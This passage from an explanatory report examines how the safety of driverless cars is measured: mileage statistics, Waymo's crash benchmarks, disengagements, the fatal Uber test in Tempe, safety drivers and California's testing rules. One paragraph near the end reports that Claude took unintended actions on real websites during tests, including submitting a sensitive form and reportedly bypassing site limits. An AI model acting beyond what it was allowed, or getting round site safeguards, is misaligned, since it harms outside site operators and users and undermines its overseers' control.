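Discarding every old mile would waste information, though, especially after a small change. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a belief to their method, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. Making the same claim for the new version takes the following additional miles without a death:

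| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles it took to test the old version from scratch because that test began with 90 percent confidence that the old version met its engineering goal. The assessor has no such belief about the new version, only 80 percent confidence that it is no worse than the old one. If the engineers can justify the original 90 percent again, starting afresh is better. The same calculation applies if the software stays the same and the car moves to another city.

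Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either counting all the old evidence or discarding it when conditions change. Their example is an unchanged car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. With 90 percent confidence that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. They have not yet extended this version of the method to software updates, which can change a car's behaviour less predictably than the weather does.

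### Can commoner events stand in for deaths?

Because deaths are so rare, developers often use less serious events as evidence of safety. By RAND's figures, it takes 65 million miles of driving to show a 20 percent reduction in the rate of reported crashes, compared with 11 billion for deaths. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, those with half as many crashes as human drivers would also cause half as many deaths.

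A driverless car may well have a different ratio of deaths to crashes, however. Suppose it rarely bumps into anything while parking but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at speed. It might have 95 crashes per 100 million miles, half the human rate, with one death for every 60 crashes. It would then cause about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, 45 percent more than human drivers do. Measuring the ratio accurately would require observing many deaths, which counting crashes was supposed to avoid.

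Serious injuries are probably a better substitute for deaths than minor crashes are, because they tend to happen in the same kinds of collision. A fair comparison also needs equally complete records for human drivers and driverless fleets. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries in ordinary traffic go unreported. If a driverless fleet reports every injury, comparison with the official human rate will make it look less safe than it is.

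Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the car, are much more common still. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 of them from 51 months of Waymo's tests in California and estimated that the cars typically drove 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one. American drivers travel about 92 million miles per death. Even if every disengagement had prevented a crash, the car could still have been as safe as a human driver if fewer than about one in 10,000 of those crashes would have been fatal. The number of disengagements doesn't measure how many would have been.

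Some disengagements involve no danger, for example when a nervous driver takes over too early or the ride is uncomfortable. In other cases neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch the road less, so disengagements could fall partly because people miss hazards. A company that regulators judge by this number has a reason to discourage drivers from taking over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe.

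Engineers can estimate the death rate from near misses when they know how often such events turn fatal. If a car repeatedly brakes late for pedestrians, they can measure how late, calculate how often it would hit someone, and use injury records to estimate how many of those people would die at each speed. This works only for faults that produce near misses. Cruise's taxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath because it had misclassified the collision, a fault that could appear only after the car had hit someone.

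## What have the records of driverless fleets shown?

Only Waymo has published enough data on its driverless miles for outsiders to apply these calculations to a real fleet. Its latest release, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), covers driving through the end of June 2026. By then its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on similar streets, but it is still unclear whether they also have fewer fatal crashes.

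### Three serious crashes

The safety page on Waymo's website gives crash rates, percentage differences and the number of crashes avoided. The counts in this table follow from those figures:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
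| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

A crash counts as serious if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury to anyone involved, whoever was at fault. This category shows the largest reduction but has the fewest crashes, with only three. The exact 95 percent Poisson interval for a count of three is 0.62 to 8.77, so Waymo's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, which is 85 to 99 percent below the benchmark. The same calculation for the 183 injury crashes gives a reduction of 79 to 85 percent. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the benchmark itself.

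According to the city figures, one of the three serious crashes was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. The total also works out to three in Waymo's figures for December 2025 and March 2026. So the fleet seems to have driven its latest 100 million miles without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance.

The count may still rise, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a June 2026 crash that could be added. A speeding SUV in Scottsdale hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record also describes a crash with a serious injury in Los Angeles in July, after the period the release covers. Even if the count through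 June doubled to six, it would still be 90 percent below the benchmark.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes per mile. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

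San Francisco has a large influence on the total because it accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers, though only 30 percent of Waymo's miles. Without San Francisco, Waymo had about 128 injury crashes against an expected 471, a reduction of 73 percent, compared with 82 percent when the city is included. An error in the city's benchmark could noticeably change the 82 percent figure, but could not account for most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

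The next step is to correct for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink to 74 percent. The correction is a national average, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

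The benchmark also has to be a rate of crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but its crash rate looks twice as high as theirs. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

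Waymo cannot adjust the human benchmark for the time of day, because the mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is suitable for comparing Waymo with present-day traffic. But a driverless taxi could have a lower crash rate than the benchmark and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone.

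### Which crashes the cars avoid

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed peer-reviewed analysis. It covers 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 percent less frequent than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99). Single-vehicle crashes and crashes with cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians were also significantly less frequent. No type was significantly more frequent.

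The newer figures show the same pattern over almost five times the distance:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and in most such crashes the Waymo is the vehicle in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 others, someone hit the Waymo from another direction. Of the remaining six, nothing touched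 the Waymo in two, and the blame was mixed or unclear in four.

A car that brakes for no reason can be partly at fault when it is hit from behind. Understanding AI found a couple of possible cases of this involving Waymos. The problem is probably not common, though, because Waymos are rear-ended less often per mile than human drivers are.

### What outside researchers found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

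Companies must report much smaller crashes than people normally report to the police. The IIHS team therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

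Crash results varied widely by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reportable crashes were 76 percent less frequent in Phoenix, 71 percent less frequent in Los Angeles and 35 percent less frequent in San Francisco. In Austin they were 4 percent more frequent, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo's own figures show a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, so the size of the reduction there depends heavily on which crashes are counted.

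IIHS chose its own method but depended on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. To test how far such descriptions can be trusted, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the reports of all driverless-car companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. Human readers may do better, but they read the same text. The form has separate fields for injuries and airbags, so counts of them depend less on how a company describes the crash.

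Insurance claims are a different kind of check, because they exclude most crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving, up to July 2024, with those expected for human drivers. NBC Bay Area reports that Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26 respectively. Because two is again a small number, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 72 to 99 percent.

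The insurance study also compared Waymo's cars with a separate group of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than average. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Older equipment in human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap, though Waymo took part in this study too.

### Objections to the comparison

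Zipper (2026) collected the main criticisms in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* in January, before the IIHS study appeared. Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer whose team tested Autoware, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to the crash and location files on its website. Anyone can use these files to repeat the calculations, but not to check the sensor recordings behind a report.

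Liu also objected that Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This is a good reason not to compare its cars with the national average, but it matters less for Waymo's own comparison, which leaves freeways out of the human benchmark. That comparison therefore doesn't measure safety on freeways, where Waymo has begun to carry passengers and where a mistake at higher speed can do more harm.

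A more serious difficulty is that driverless cars often travel empty, which makes a crash less likely to injure anyone. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Among the more severe crashes in Jang's data, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28 percent rose to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

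Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also 82 percent less frequent. This convincingly answers the claim that empty seats explain most of the advantage. Empty seats may still explain part of the reduction in injuries, but the published rates don't show how much.

Koopman and Liu also question whether Waymo should pool miles from different versions of its software. Koopman would "reset the odometer" after every major update. Waymo says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and that recent driving dominates the total. More than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026. The pooled record is good evidence of how the versions have performed on average, but a bad update could be on the road for weeks before it affected these figures.

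A lower crash rate per mile also does not guarantee fewer crashes overall, since robotaxis could add traffic. Waymo claims that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel out its benefit, but the effect depends on how many of its miles replace human driving. At an injury crash rate 82 percent below the benchmark, total injury crashes fall as long as more than 18 percent of Waymo's miles replace human driving. If people took robotaxis mainly instead of trains or walking, the number of crashes could rise.

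### Dangers that never enter the crash rate

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not list untouched vehicles either. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways mistakenly drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI found only two such crashes among its 78, so including them would hardly change the rate. But robotaxis may cause more of these crashes than human drivers do, and nobody has a human figure for comparison.

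Some dangerous driving causes no crash, so it doesn't appear in injury counts. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times in one school year, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. A child getting off a bus could step in front of a passing car. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software responsible.

The problem continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car sent a question about a stopped school bus to a remote agent in Michigan. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the agent answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same mistake.

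That case also shows that Waymo's crash rate measures its cars together with the people who assist them remotely, just as the breast-screening trial measured software and radiologists together. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim should describe this human help. Waymo replies that the German certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. The record remains valid for the service as Waymo runs it, but it would not apply if each agent had to look after many more cars.

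Federal crash data also rarely include incidents in which driverless cars block roads, according to The Verge Today. Many Waymos stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to the same report. If a patient died because a Waymo delayed an ambulance, the death would not be counted as a crash death.

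Regulators can investigate individual events even when the overall rate is good. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an evaluation, and the NTSB opened its own inquiry. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and that in its computer model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14. The model does not show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school while parents were dropping off their children.

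### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate and says it has not driven far enough to compare one. It has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. In one, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car.

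Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one per 80 million. But two deaths are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison is also too harsh on Waymo, because the national rate includes the miles driven by both cars in a fatal two-car crash, while Raifman's includes only the Waymo's miles.

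More driving has since moved the figure the other way. Waymo counted three serious crashes through June, including fatal ones. If that count is complete, the fleet had at most one fatal crash per 90 million miles, which is slightly better than the national average but just as inconclusive. Another death followed in Dallas in August. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes how an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo that had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

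Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo would need another eight and a half years to reach that total at its April to June 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, or less if its fleet grows. The company also cites its own study, which reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The study suggests how the cars might save lives, but it has the usual weaknesses of simulation and covers only crashes that human drivers caused.

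### Fleets with less public data

Other American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and they have not volunteered it. IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 involving Cruise, but could not calculate a rate for either. Driverless crashes are also awkward to identify in the records. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver while Cruise entered "Remote", so a researcher who searched only for "None" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

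Tesla discloses even less. Understanding AI found that Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but that the company redacts almost everything important, including its descriptions of the crashes. Alvarez's outlet, EVwire, reported in November 2026 that Tesla's robotaxi area in Austin had grown to about 440 square miles. That figure does not show how far the cars have driven or how often a supervisor intervened.

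A run of months without injuries is hard to interpret without the mileage. If Tesla's cars had driven 1 million miles in that time, the zero-failure rule would show only that their injury-crash rate was below about three per million miles, barely below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. Over 20 million miles, the same record would be excellent evidence of safety. Tesla could show which case is closer by publishing the mileage.

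Chinese fleets may have as much experience as Waymo had a year earlier. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. But the public cannot learn from this experience, because China's government publishes no crash data for these cars. Steven Shladover, a Berkeley researcher, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts about the cars' failures. In April, Apollo Go's taxis stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

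### What came before the record

Waymo's results are strong evidence that its service causes fewer injuries per mile than human drivers do in the places where it operates. They do not apply to Tesla's cars, which use different software and sensors. The results also came only after the public had begun riding in the cars. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In its first comparison with human crash rates, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023. They advised readers to treat the results as one sign of growing confidence, alongside other methods in a safety case.

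Even a fleet with no serious crashes must drive about 14 million miles to show that it does better than human drivers, according to the zero-failure rule and a human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. All of that driving exposes passengers and pedestrians to the cars before the claim has statistical support. Waymo accordingly says that it decides whether to release a version based on its safety case, which draws on simulation, road tests and design reviews, and uses its crash record to check those decisions afterwards.

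The same order applies whenever the company substantially changes the software or enters a new kind of place. None of the five areas in its record gets much snow, so a release in a city with snowy winters will need other evidence.

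## What are the risks and limits of testing in real conditions?

A company that wants evidence about snowy roads has to drive its test cars among people who never agreed to take part. Most precautions that protect those people, such as a safety driver or a low speed limit, also make the results less informative about ordinary use. In the best-known fatal test, the company had left out several available precautions, so the case is stronger evidence against careless testing than against road testing in general.

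### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Object type assigned by the software | Predicted movement or response |
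|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software holds back braking for one second |
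| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it identified the danger.

Uber had restricted emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required more than about three-quarters of the car's maximum braking, the software waited one second for the danger to pass or for the safety driver to act. If it was then too late to avoid the collision, the car slowed only gently, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

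The car was a Volvo XC90, whose own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its standard system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers, also restaged the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

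The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. Uber's division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager responsible solely for safety. A camera filmed each safety driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from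 two people to one so it could run more cars.

Uber already knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers on a closed course where motorised dummies did this, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met people doing it on the road. Uber later changed the software, and Fortune (2019) reports the company's claim that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

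### Protecting people who never agreed to take part

A passenger can refuse to ride in a test car, but a pedestrian may not know that one is coming. The EU's consent rules for real-world tests do not clearly cover passers-by. Researchers in emergency medicine have a similar problem, because an unconscious patient cannot consent. American rules sometimes let them enrol such patients without consent, but they must first consult the local community and publish their plans, and an independent committee must monitor the trial.

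A public authority's review of a road-testing plan can substitute for consent if the authority can refuse the plan. In 2018 Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application explaining how the company would manage crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and that experts review it before the state grants a permit.

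Defenders of road tests can fairly say that pedestrians never consented to the risk from human drivers either. That suggests a minimum standard that a test should not put bystanders in more danger than ordinary traffic does. Uber's test probably failed to meet it, since the same car with its factory braking switched on would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her much more slowly.

Companies usually limit the danger by testing in stages. They start with few cars, low speeds and a safety driver, then relax one limit at a time if the results are good. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the department adopted in April. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to offer a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000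 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Companies must also prepare a safety case, and the department can limit a fleet's size, its speed, and the locations and weather in which it operates.

Completing the minimum test mileage is weak evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, or some 560,000 miles, which is 11 times California's minimum for a light vehicle.

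Early stages of testing also leave out the conditions that matter most later. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. Its software no longer held back emergency braking, and the company reported no increase in false alarms. But a car needs more than three times as much distance to brake to a stop from 45 mph as from 25 mph. At the higher speed, the software has to assess objects much farther away, where the sensors pick up less detail, so false alarms may increase.

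Stopping rules set out in advance which events will pause a trial. Counting crashes would probably not have helped in Tempe. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, roughly, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A better warning came from the few camera recordings that supervisors checked, which showed 18 safety drivers breaking the company's phone rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but kept testing with one person per car. A rule to pause testing after a few phone violations could have taken effect before the crash.

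Stopping a trial early makes the failure rate harder to estimate. Suppose a car has one serious failure per 100,000 miles on average, and the trial ends at the first one. Half of such trials would end within about 69,000 miles. In those trials, dividing one failure by the miles driven would give a rate at least 44 percent too high.

Tests of software agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but the sites' operators and users had presumably not agreed to be part of a test. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During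 Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Offline testing protects outsiders only if the test environment has no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier incident in which an outside evaluator's environment allowed internet access by mistake. Offline tests also provide less evidence, because a copied website does not change or respond as a real one does, and a model may behave differently if it detects the copy.

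### What a safety driver hides

A good safety driver prevents the very failures that a test is meant to count. Waymo's engineers measured the effect in their own early record. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles. To find out what would have happened without each takeover, they used a "what if" simulation:

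1. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment before the safety driver took over.
2. The software version that was in the car continues the drive.
3. A program checks whether the car's simulated path crosses the recorded path of anyone nearby.
4. If it does, a model of human reactions replaces the recording, since a real person might have braked or swerved, and the program checks again for contact.

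The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulation showed another 29 that safety drivers had probably prevented. Of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag did or would have deployed, five were simulated. Counting only actual contacts would have missed most of the failures, including most of the serious ones.

The simulated contacts also involved a different mix of crashes. Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions, which a safety driver can do little to prevent when another car approaches from behind. Only 2 of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, and 14 were angled collisions, mostly involving a turning vehicle. From the actual contacts alone, the main problem would have seemed to be other drivers running into the cars.

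Like any such reconstruction, this one depends on its model, which covers only a few seconds after each takeover and assumes one fixed human reaction to each situation. The model belongs to Waymo, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure of 29.

Safety drivers prevent fewer failures when their attention slips. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of studies on where drivers look, reports that people using partial automation look away from the road more and take up other activities. They are less distracted in heavy traffic or poor visibility, and when researchers tell them to watch the traffic, they can be more aware of it than people driving manually. Instructions alone were not enough in Tempe, though, where the safety driver had at least three weeks of training. According to *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*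 (2026), the attention needed for a prompt takeover also varies greatly between people, so a test result depends partly on who the safety driver is.

Better software can make safety drivers less reliable, because people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the safety driver catches 99 percent of them. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the safety driver, who now has little to do, catches only 90 percent. One mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles, so the test is as dangerous as before.

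After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the safety driver looks away for several seconds. These measures protect the public, but because an attentive crew prevents more failures, engineers have to rely even more on simulation to learn how the car would perform on its own.

Silent running, often called shadow mode, avoids the problem of an idle supervisor. A person drives as usual while the software receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, without controlling the car. Uber could have used this method to find that its software kept changing how it classified people crossing the road. Hospitals can do the same with diagnostic software by hiding its results from doctors until they have made their own decisions.

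Testing software without letting it act cannot show the consequences of its decisions. If the software would have braked two seconds before the human driver did, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Nor can the test show whether small steering errors would build up, because the human is steering. In a hospital, a silent trial can count missed diagnoses and false alarms but cannot show whether doctors would act on a correct alarm.

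### California's takeover counts

From 2014, California required companies to report every year how often safety drivers took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that these reports are not designed for comparing companies, though journalists and investors could easily use them to rank companies by miles per takeover.

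One reason is that hardly any of these takeovers, or disengagements, prevent a collision. In Waymo's study, more than 99.9 percent would have led to no contact. Since the other takeovers produced 29 simulated contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers in all. (Waymo counted every switch to manual control, a broader definition than California's.)

The counts also depend on the route and on company policy. A company that tests downtown and tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt will probably report more takeovers per mile than one that tests on quiet suburban streets, even if its software is better. The reports also left out commercial services and tests in other states. Inattentive safety drivers lower the counts too, so in the example of the car that improved tenfold, takeovers would fall elevenfold.

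The California DMV has now dropped the requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The April rules, parts of which are still being phased in, replace them with reports of system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles, traffic violations, crashes and miles driven.

These are closer to safety, but the Tempe crash shows gaps in two of them. A takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the department defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably. Uber's car reported no sensor or system failure that night. It is unclear whether the company would have had to report the takeover if an attentive safety driver had saved Herzberg.

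Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. In the second when Uber's software held back the brakes, the car slowed by only about 1.2 metres per second. A low count can so mean either that a car drives smoothly or that it brakes too little, and only the crash reports can help distinguish the two.

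### Conditions that testers cannot control

Real traffic rarely produces the situations testers most need. On the stretch of road where Herzberg died, a one-day count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians, while about 16,800 northbound vehicles passed on an average day. No pedestrian injuries had been recorded there in the previous ten years. A test car could pass many times without meeting anyone in the road, so a record free of incidents would mostly reflect the lack of pedestrians in its path.

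When something dangerous happens, nobody can repeat it exactly. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car at 5 mph towards an officer holding a bicycle, in the same lighting. At that speed they could check how far away a driver could see a person, but they could not reproduce the encounter. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk because the recordings did not show her exact speed and angle.

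Results also depend on where and when testing takes place. Schwall and colleagues left out supervised driving from 2020 because the pandemic had changed Phoenix's traffic, and they chose a full year to even out seasonal differences. Their driverless cars did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms, or on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. The record therefore covers one area's roads in 2019, with that year's software.

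Testers have more control on closed tracks than on public roads. They can send the same dummy across the car's path at the same speed 50 times, change only the lighting, and let the car fail without a safety driver stepping in. But they have to choose each situation, so track tests miss most of the surprises that justify testing on roads. Waymo adds each takeover from its road tests to a library of scenarios and runs later software against that library, which makes rare events repeatable, although only in simulation.

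### Cost and delay

Road testing is expensive, which favours large companies. In Tempe alone, one of five places where it tested, Uber had 40 cars, 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. California's minimum of 50,000 miles per stage is far less demanding. Ten cars averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day would finish a stage in 25 days. Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 miles per stage, which would take ten trucks averaging 50 mph 125 days. Small companies are at a much greater disadvantage if buyers or regulators want statistical proof that deaths are rare, which takes hundreds of millions of miles.

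A small company can reduce the cost by making a narrower safety claim. A slow shuttle on a private campus can do less harm than a taxi on city streets, so it needs less evidence before release. Companies can also share test tracks and recordings of dangerous situations. But the campus results would not support a later move to city streets. Shared recordings also come from other companies' cars, whose sensors may have been in different places.

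The objection about delay is more serious. If a new product is safer than what people use now, more people die for every month that testing delays its release. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 1,000 people a year, and driverless cars are ready to take over a tenth of the driving. If they halve the death rate for that tenth, immediate release would save 50 lives a year.

However, nobody knows beforehand whether the cars are safer. If they double the death rate instead, immediate release would cause 100 extra deaths a year. With even odds between the two, it would cause an average of 25 extra deaths a year. The argument for skipping tests works in this example only if the company has evidence to justify being more than two-thirds sure that its cars are the safer kind. When simulation, track tests and earlier road tests already provide that evidence, further delay would be expected to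 cause avoidable deaths, which regulators should count.

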